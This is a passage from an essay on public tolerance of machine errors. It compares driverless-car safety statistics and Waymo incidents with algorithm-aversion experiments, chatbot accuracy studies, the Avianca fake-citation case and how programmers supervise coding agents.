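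A related objection is that bystanders never agreed to take part. The British researcher Jack Stilgoe calls the arrival of driverless taxis in London a "social experiment" and expects the public to want safety, transparency and equity, according to Highways News' *A fascinating social experiment*. But pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and it is hard to see how a change wrongs people if it makes them much less likely to be hit. If the cars are as safe as they seem, lack of consent is a much weaker objection to the risk they pose.

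The objection about consent is much stronger against releasing cars early so that they can learn. Some people would be hurt in the first years so that others could be safer decades later, and many of those hurt would not even be customers. Consent also covers more than physical risk, such as who may set conditions on the service and who gets to see its data. A good crash record doesn't settle whether cities should have a say in regulating the taxis. Stilgoe notes that British cities will have one.

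### One fault in every car

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept driving on city streets. It said there had been no injuries or collisions.

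Waymo had already stopped freeway service once that year, after similar incidents in May, and began bringing it back in late July with what it thought was a fix. Its cars kept entering construction zones afterward, so the ability to correct every car at once, the usual reassurance about shared software, did not solve the problem.

Still, a shared fault doesn't by itself cancel a large average benefit. Suppose driverless cars did half of American driving with 80% fewer deaths, cutting deaths in that half of the traffic from about 50 a day to 10. Then a bad update makes the cars ten times as deadly as before, or twice as deadly as human drivers, and the company takes a week to notice. About 630 more people would die. Without the update, the cars would have saved about 14,700 lives over the year, so the bad week would cancel around 4% of the gain.

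That would also be one of the worst transport disasters in American history, and the kind of event that people in Slovic's studies dreaded most. A regulator could reasonably accept a slightly smaller average benefit to make such a disaster less likely, for instance by having companies send each update to a few cars first. This objection applies even if Waymo's record holds, because the record covers past software. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, making the same point about Waymo's constantly changing cars. The objection supports checks on updates and limits on particular roads, like California's, but gives little reason to keep the cars off every street.

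### How many miles would prove a difference

A rule that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers is useless if nobody can tell when they reach that level. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that demonstrating a driverless car's reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

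The smallest of these figures, 275 million miles, is based on an assumed rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, they would have about three deaths over that distance. When three deaths are expected, the chance of none is about 5%, so a fleet that covered the distance without a death would probably be safer than human drivers.

Waymo has now driven about that far. According to Slotkin, two people had died by July 2026 in crashes that involved its driverless cars, and the Waymo was not at fault in either. Excluding those crashes would be fair only if the human figure also excluded deaths in which the driver was not at fault. Two deaths when three were expected is no evidence that Waymo's cars are either safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

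Small safety improvements take far longer to prove than large ones. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 225 years, or about 5 billion miles, to show a death rate 20% below the human one. By the same standard, showing a 10% improvement would take more than 20 billion miles, or over a century at Waymo's recent pace. RAND's early policy would therefore release cars whose lower death rate nobody could confirm beforehand. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that researchers still needed a way to know when a car had reached a given level of safety.

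Injury rates can be compared sooner than death rates because injuries are more common. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from outside the company, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

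David Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, published in January 2026, answers the question in its title with "We don't know." The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that it makes no sense to pool Waymo with weaker companies such as Cruise. The reply is right about injuries, but Zipper is still right about deaths and about every company that doesn't publish its mileage.

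The comparison also depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark, especially when the machine's advantage is small. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, disputes a report's claim that driverless taxis in New York would cause more deaths and serious injuries than the for-hire cars they replace. Suppose, for illustration, that professional drivers crash half as often as the average driver. A machine 80% safer than average would still be 60% safer than the professionals, but one only 10% safer than average, RAND's figure, would crash 80% more often than they do.

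### Whether a bad crash could undo the gain

Kalra has also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and cause more deaths than any delay. Kalra thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman explains how such a backlash might start. People who read about a crash ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, without considering the crashes that never happened. Koopman lists five mistakes the Cruise taxi made in October 2023. Several were close to what a human driver might have done, such as braking too late for a person thrown into its lane. Koopman expects most people would find it hardest to forgive the taxi for driving off with the victim underneath, which was less like a human driver's mistake.

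Suppose, in the simple model, that an early launch ends in a ban and driverless cars return only after 25 years, five years later than if everyone had waited. They would then save about 11,000 lives over 30 years, compared with 44,000 for waiting and 275,000 for an early launch that goes well. Even if waiting removed the danger of a backlash completely, it would save more lives on average only if the chance of such a ban were above about seven in eight.

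Experience so far doesn't suggest odds like that, since Waymo kept growing after Cruise's crash. But no driverless taxi has yet killed a child in a way that any human driver would have avoided, and Koopman expects every company to eventually have a severe crash that it can't blame on someone else. The possibility is a good reason for companies to be honest about failures and expand gradually, but a weak reason to wait until the cars are nearly perfect.

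### Supervised systems

Delaying the widespread use of self-driving systems leads to more deaths only if the systems have fewer deaths per mile than the drivers they replace, or soon will. Neither has been established for supervised systems. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that such systems are a convenience and do nothing for safety, and that the documented improvements come from other features. IIHS later reached a similar view of older systems, and no fair comparison yet shows how safe FSD is.

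The remaining argument is that self-driving systems get safer by learning from more miles. Waymo has the strong published safety record for driving with nobody at the wheel, even though Tesla has far more miles to learn from. Tesla's customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025, more than twenty times the distance Waymo's cars had covered without a driver by June 2026. Miles may help, but equipment, design and the choice of where to drive evidently matter as well.

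A believer in the learning argument could still reply that even a small speedup in development would save more lives than FSD's added risk would take. In the simple model, bringing nearly perfect cars to market in year 19 instead of year 20 saves about 9,000 lives over 30 years, while the 10% rise in risk imagined earlier for FSD would have caused fewer than seven deaths over those 6 billion miles. But nobody has shown that FSD's data will bring a driverless car forward even by a week, and people could use a calculation with such large distant benefits to justify almost any harm today.

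Tesla could also collect the same data with stricter monitoring of its drivers. Koopman told Congress that cars with poor monitoring are prone to injuring and killing people, and IIHS rated the Model 3's safeguards poor. Requiring better safeguards would not delay the technology, so the deaths that a delay might cause are not a reason to oppose requiring them.

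## Experiments on erring algorithms in forecasting and medicine

The driving studies can't show whether people are strict with machines in general or only with machines that could kill them. Psychologists have studied the broader question with forecasting tasks, in which an error costs the participant a few cents and the researchers know how much better the algorithm forecasts than the participants do.

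### Watching a model make mistakes

The phenomenon takes its name from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

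The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model forecast 15 applicants and saw the correct answer each time. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. A third saw both their own results and the model's, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose between the model's forecasts and their own for ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

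A later study used the same four groups with 1,036 people online, who ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Each person made one paid forecast, worth up to $1. The model was much more accurate than the participants, with an average error of about four ranks compared with their eight. The share of each group that chose the model can be calculated from the counts in *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*.

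| What participants had seen | Chose the model, business school task | Chose the model, airline task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

People who had seen the model err were much less likely to choose it, but seeing their own errors hardly reduced their willingness to rely on their own forecasts. Of those who saw both kinds of errors, about two thirds in the business school task and nine in ten in the airline task had seen the model outperform them. In another study, seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, so vanity isn't the whole explanation.

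The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is not. Watching the model perform lowered the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in the business school task and by less than 15 in the airline task, which had more participants and a better model. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study to check a smaller one, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

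The business school model was also not very accurate. Its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' forecasts by about 27. If applicants' true ranks were spread evenly, guessing the 50th percentile every time would produce an average error of 25. People who gave up on the model after 15 disappointing forecasts had some reason to, but they would have done better to keep using it because their own forecasts were worse.

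Inflated expectations explain part of the lost confidence. In the airline task, people who had not seen the model perform thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got about six. Those who had seen it perform guessed about 15.

People who had seen both sets of forecasts in the airline task estimated, on average, that the model's error was smaller than their own (6.5 ranks against 8.3), yet 58% of them chose their own forecasts. Some of that 58% may have believed they were more accurate than the model. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human, so a belief that the model was worse can't fully explain the choice.

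These experiments differ from driving in how often people see an error. Nearly every forecast is wrong by some amount, so participants repeatedly saw the model make errors. A passenger in a driverless taxi usually has an uneventful trip and hears about failures from the news, as everyone else does. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. This could help explain why riders are more comfortable with driverless taxis than other people are, although riders probably liked the idea more to begin with.

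### A small amount of control

FSD's regular users have seen it make mistakes and kept using it, which seems to contradict these results. One difference is that FSD users can overrule the car, whereas people in the 2015 experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts. They told 288 people that a model for predicting students' maths test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and offered up to $5 for accurate forecasts. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely.

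The amount of control made little difference. In a second study with 816 people online, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 or five percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was two. People limited to two percentiles seem to have chosen the model because they wanted some say in the result. They can hardly have expected to fix its mistakes, since so small an adjustment does very little about an average error of 17.5 percentiles. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) likewise lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion.

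A supervised car resembles the adjustable model, and a driverless taxi resembles the one that people could only accept or reject. If drivers think as these forecasters did, having a steering wheel and a brake pedal could make FSD acceptable to them even in situations where they would have too little warning to use either, as in some of the low-visibility crashes.

The comparison with driving is limited because adjusting a forecast takes a few seconds, while supervising a car takes constant attention. The forecasters' adjustments also did little good. In a third study, people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2), and people who could change it freely did worse (20.3). A driver who brakes for a cyclist the software has missed may prevent a crash, so wanting control is more reasonable with a car than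 with a forecast.

People also want control when the forecaster is human. In another experiment, the share of people willing to rely on a stranger's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust them. The share willing to rely on an algorithm's forecasts rose by about as much, from 46% to 69%. The desire for control therefore can't explain why someone would ride with a human taxi driver but refuse a driverless taxi, since they can't take the wheel in either. It may explain why the same person would buy FSD, since they can take the wheel in their own car.

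Using an adjustable model also seemed to improve people's opinion of it. In the third study, everyone made ten forecasts under one set of rules, learned how they had done, and then chose the rules for ten more. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. However, the latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate theirs would be. Supervised driving might prepare people for driverless cars in the same way, but in the AAA Foundation's surveys, American drivers have grown more comfortable with supervised systems and less comfortable with driverless ones.

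An experiment could test whether a little control makes people more willing to ride in driverless taxis. Waymo's passengers can already tell the car to pull over, though this gives them far less control than a steering wheel would. Researchers could describe the same taxi to two groups, mention this option to only one, and compare what share of each group would ride.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

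Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and estimated again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

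The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45. For someone whose first guess was 143 pounds, 20 pounds below the advice, that meant moving up 9 pounds to 152. People who thought the advice came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, which would have moved the same guess to 149. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they predicted the rank of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

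People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, some participants read that their advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, while others read that it came from one randomly chosen person. The first group moved their estimates 34% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 24%. An average of 314 guesses is usually far better than one person's own guess, so the first group should have moved nearly all the way.

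Professionals were less receptive in a study where 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 ordinary people made forecasts on subjects such as Brexit and cyberattacks. The professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind. Among participants who got advice from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the ordinary people. If the same is true of driving, people who consider themselves expert drivers may be the hardest to persuade.

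### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose to use it, and Logg and colleagues never showed their participants an error. People can trust an algorithm more than a human before seeing either perform, and still give up on the algorithm sooner than on the human after a mistake.

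Willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a forecast beforehand. They found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. The driver of a supervised car compares the software with their own driving, while a passenger in a driverless taxi could compare it with a stranger's.

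A meta-analysis by Lu and seven co-authors, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, pooled 163 studies and suggests that the kind of task also matters. The researchers propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require treating each person as an individual. Where both conditions held, the preference for AI averaged a modest 0.27 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person rated the AI and another rated the human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58 times in 100.

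On this account, most resistance to driverless taxis should come from doubts about how well they drive, since taking a passenger across town requires little knowledge of who the passenger is. That fits YouGov's finding that most Americans think an average human driver is safer.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight overall preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, the human would get the higher rating about 56 times in 100. The preference varied with the subject and with the name researchers gave the AI. According to *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, which accompanies the analysis, the preference was also smaller in more realistic studies. Questionnaires about imaginary machines may therefore exaggerate how many people would refuse real ones, which is a reason to be cautious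 about polls of people who have never seen a driverless taxi.

Some recent experiments find no aversion to algorithms on average. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, some labelled as human and some as an algorithm's. They did not systematically favour the human ones. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. An even split can include a firm minority on each side, and a minority that stayed opposed whatever it learned would be a problem for a self-driving taxi company even if the average person were neutral.

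Attempts to reduce aversion have worked modestly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on such attempts and found an average effect of 0.23, which is small by the usual standards. The first study of adjustable models found a much larger effect, a jump from 32% to 76%. The 89 results don't contradict that study, because they cover many methods besides letting people adjust the output, but it would be unwise to expect so large an effect elsewhere.

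These reviews support only a weak form of the claim that people dislike algorithms. They don't undermine the finding that people are less likely to use an algorithm after seeing it make an error, because most of the studies they combine compare people's general preferences. But the original evidence for that finding comes from experiments with simple statistical models and mostly young or online participants. The finding may not apply in the same way to people who now use AI every day and have already seen it make many mistakes.

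### Patients and medical AI

People seem more reluctant to rely on AI when the decision concerns their own body. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use a medical service, and would pay less for it, if a machine provided it, even when they read that the machine was as accurate as a doctor. The main reason was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual were more resistant.

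The resistance disappeared when a doctor made the decision with the AI's support, or when participants were judging care for somebody else. Similarly, people prefer supervised cars to driverless ones and want less automation for themselves than for others. The reasons may differ, since Agarwal and colleagues attributed the wish for less automation to people's high opinion of their own driving.

In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents said an AI that screens for disease should perform better than the average specialist, and 80% said so of an AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. Adding a human supervisor therefore does not always lower the standard that a machine must meet. The higher standard makes sense for specialists, because a tool that is worse than its user has little to offer. FSD's buyers, by contrast, pay to be relieved of work,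 and a system that drives slightly worse than they do can still provide that.

In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women regarded any missed cancer as devastating but were much more accepting of a miss by a radiologist than by AI, because they thought it was human to err. Most expected health care technology to work without errors and questioned why it would be introduced otherwise.

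Two of the women gave a better reason, saying that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day affects only a few patients, while an AI could repeat the same mistake everywhere. People make the same argument about a fault shared by every driverless car, and it doesn't depend on prejudice against machines. Patients in the focus groups described in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* also worried about errors from biased training data, although they liked that an AI reading scans never gets tired.

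### What error rate hospital staff would accept

The radiology department at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen measured this difference after an AI program misread the first patient's X-ray. The department had spent nearly a year preparing to use the program, which looks for osteoarthritis in the knee. The mistake made the team wonder how many errors they should accept. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how they put that question to colleagues at a morning conference, using an anonymous polling app.

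The 44 staff in the analysis, including secretaries as well as radiologists, would on average accept an error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from an AI. In earlier tests, human readers had disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such X-rays, and this program had disagreed on 13%. The staff would therefore accept roughly the error rate that human readers have, but a program that performed about as well as those readers would make nearly twice as many errors as the staff would accept from an AI.

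This result is quite uncertain. The researchers excluded one person who would accept errors in 30% of human readings and 80% of the AI's. That was sensible, since this person had probably misread the question. But including them shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could then explain it. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which gave them a number to compare the AI with. The participants were hospital staff, some of whom may have feared for their jobs, so their answers are weak evidence of what patients or the public would accept.

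Taken at face value, the staff's answers mean that they wanted the AI to be about 1.7 times as accurate as a human. Liu and colleagues inferred a ratio of between four and five for driverless cars. People may be stricter with cars because misreading an image of a knee rarely kills anyone, but the two studies used such different methods that comparing them can't establish this. An experiment would have to ask the same people the same question about both kinds of system.

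### When one failure counts against other machines

People seem to generalise more readily from an algorithm's mistake than from a human's. In the 13 studies reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), 3,724 people learned of a mistake by either an AI or a human in a public service, such as deciding who gets benefits, and then judged how likely another AI or human was to fail. An AI's failure lowered confidence in other AI systems more than a human's failure lowered confidence in other humans.

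The researchers attribute this result to people seeing AI systems as a group of outsiders who are all much alike, but humans as individuals. The result is fairly secure for the services they studied, because they preregistered all 13 studies and found it in several areas of policy. But participants answered questions soon after reading about errors, so the studies don't show how long the distrust lasts or whether it changes what people use.

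Whether it is reasonable to generalise from one machine's failure to other machines depends on what they have in common. A failure by one Waymo car is evidence about the others. A failure by a Cruise taxi is much weaker evidence about Waymo, which wrote its own software, and almost none about a program that reads X-rays. If people treat all of these as "AI", a careless company can damage the reputation of a careful one. This may have happened after the Tempe crash, when fear of self-driving cars in general rose although only Uber's car had hit anyone.

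People also generalise from an AI's performance on one kind of task to its performance on others. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do. They infer too much about its general ability when it fails at something easy for humans or succeeds at something hard for them. In a field experiment with an AI that gave advice to parents, users read more into unhelpful answers that were less like what a person might have said, even when these were as uninformative about the AI's quality as other unhelpful answers.

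Driving software often fails in ways that seem strange to people. Almost any driver can handle a dark traffic light, so a row of driverless taxis stuck in a blackout looks like proof of incompetence, even if the same cars are very good at avoiding pedestrians. In a supervised car, overestimating the software may be more dangerous than underestimating it. A driver who watches FSD handle a difficult junction may assume that it can also see a stopped car in the fog, and look away.

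## Chatbots and coding agents: daily use despite known errors

AI companies offer chatbots on much the same terms as Tesla offers FSD. The product is useful, the press has covered its errors for years, and the maker tells customers to watch for them. OpenAI, for example, warns users below ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. Chatbot users are a much broader group than FSD subscribers, so their habits are better evidence of what ordinary people will tolerate.

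### Use, worry and trust

About 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Only 16% of adults expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February. This appears to be the same sample in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. If so, at least a fifth of adults both use chatbots and would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, because the two shares add up to 120%.

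Worry about AI has not kept people from using it. In a June survey published in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share had barely changed from 51% in 2024, while chatbot use had risen by about half. But the question was about AI's growing role in general, so someone who fears for their job can answer "concerned" and still ask a chatbot for a recipe.

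*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that asked the same people about use and trust. Of those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who used it for advice. Yet only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, while 64% said they used it to get an answer faster and more easily. FSD users also talk mostly about relief from work, so in both cases people seem to want help that is good enough and saves effort.

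People who don't use chatbots trust them much less. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted the news that chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. As with driverless taxis, this may be because people who already trust the product are more likely to try it.

Some people also see AI-generated answers or summaries in search engines without asking for them, though they can scroll past. In Simon's survey, 57% had seen or used one in the past week.

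### What testers count as an error

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, on questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

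Other tests have found much higher error rates. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results for elections. An earlier test by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, covered news in general. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* describes the 2,709 answers in that test, which were in 14 languages and came from free versions of four chatbots, and AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* breaks down the problems.

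| Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to vote, October 2026 | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% | Gardner |
| How to vote, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% | Gardner |
| All election topics, October 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% | Gardner |
| Elections, May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% | Bloomberg Government |
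| Elections, May 2026 | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% | Bloomberg Government |
| News, October 2025 | Major accuracy problem | 20% | AIB |
| News, October 2025 | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% | AIB |
| News, October 2025 | Any problem at all | 81% | Search Engine Journal |

The same set of news answers could be reported as having an error rate of 20% or 81%, depending on how strictly errors are counted. The stricter counts include missing or misleading attributions, which matter a lot to broadcasters and perhaps less to someone who only wants to know who won. The news test is also more than a year old, and the chatbots have changed since.

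In the voting test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten, so an average across the seven products is a poor guide for any one user. Anthropic objected that part of the test went through its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The non-profit said it had got similar results on the ordinary website.

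Harder tasks produce more errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't happening.

Most of these tests don't show how often the same voter would have gone wrong using a search engine or asking a neighbour. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did compare chatbots with search engines, using false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. If that holds more widely, people who get AI answers without choosing to are getting worse answers than people who use chatbots.

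### Errors nobody notices

Trust of 75% is defensible given these error rates. If nine answers in ten are right, a user has good reason to believe any particular one. But users probably underestimate how often chatbots are wrong, because a false answer usually looks just like a true one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot five factual questions a day, one answer in ten is wrong, and they notice a tenth of the errors. Over a year, they get about 180 wrong answers to about 1,800 questions but notice only 18, so the chatbot seems to them to be wrong 1% of the time.

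This may be the main reason daily users have not lost confidence the way participants did in the forecasting experiments, where they saw every error. FSD drivers are in between, since they notice only some of its errors.

Users can find the other errors only by checking, and many don't. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. Among those who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. The Australian figures were 57% and 59% respectively (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). In the same survey, more than half of people worldwide were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals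 trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, when fewer people used these tools, so the shares may well have changed.

"Complacent" may be too harsh for some of this behavior. The survey figures don't show how often people skipped the check or what they were working on, and checking everything would be foolish. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches any error, and that 5.9% of answers could mislead the user. Checking is then worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer would set the user back more than about 34 minutes (2 ÷ 0.059). A bad recipe substitution might not do that. But people who miss a registration deadline lose their vote, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) mentions a case in which Claude gave deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

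It is harder to establish whether people check more when more is at stake. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos survey in Britain in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The survey was for an association of online publishers, who lose money when people don't click. Clicks are also a crude measure of checking, since people may click out of interest or check an answer elsewhere. In the Reuters Institute's data from 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the source, which is less than half of those users. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify the news, which suggests that some of them take the warnings seriously.

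### The lawyers who filed invented cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, represented a man who said a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and LoDuca signed a brief citing several cases that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them. When the court asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that the case was.

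In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Much of the criticism concerned the lawyers' later decision to stand by the cases after others had questioned them. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

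This is the same division of blame that Beckers and colleagues found for the inattentive driver Robyn, but it is easier to defend because Schwartz had weeks to check the cases, and could have looked up each one in a legal database within minutes, while Robyn had only moments to react. But Schwartz told the court that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. If that is true, this was not a known failure for him, and he can't really be said to have accepted it.

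Later lawyers can hardly make that excuse, since newspapers around the world covered the case. Even so, the share of lawyers using AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, according to the American Bar Association's surveys. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI, many involving people who represented themselves. The count doesn't show whether lawyers became more careless, because far more of them were using the tools, and opponents and judges had learned to look for fakes.

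The rise in use also does not show that the sanctions had no effect. Some lawyers may have begun to check every citation or moved to specialised tools, and they would still appear in the survey as users. But the sanctions evidently did not drive the profession away from the product. A lawyer who reads about Schwartz can conclude that his mistake was not checking, and keep using the product. A Tesla owner might respond the same way after reading about McGee's dropped phone.

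### How programmers supervise coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, so its errors can do damage before anyone reads the result. Most people have never relied on an agent of any kind. In Simon's survey, 67% had not used one in the past week and only 14% had used one for a real task. Programmers, however, use them heavily. Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

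Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's records show how users' supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

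Programmers who stop approving every step may be watching for the moments that need them, unlike the Volvo drivers, who paid less attention as the weeks went by. But the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could also reflect a change in how programmers step in, without them watching more closely. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, which is the only option left once they switch off the approval requests. Experienced users also set harder tasks, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, and harder tasks go wrong more often.

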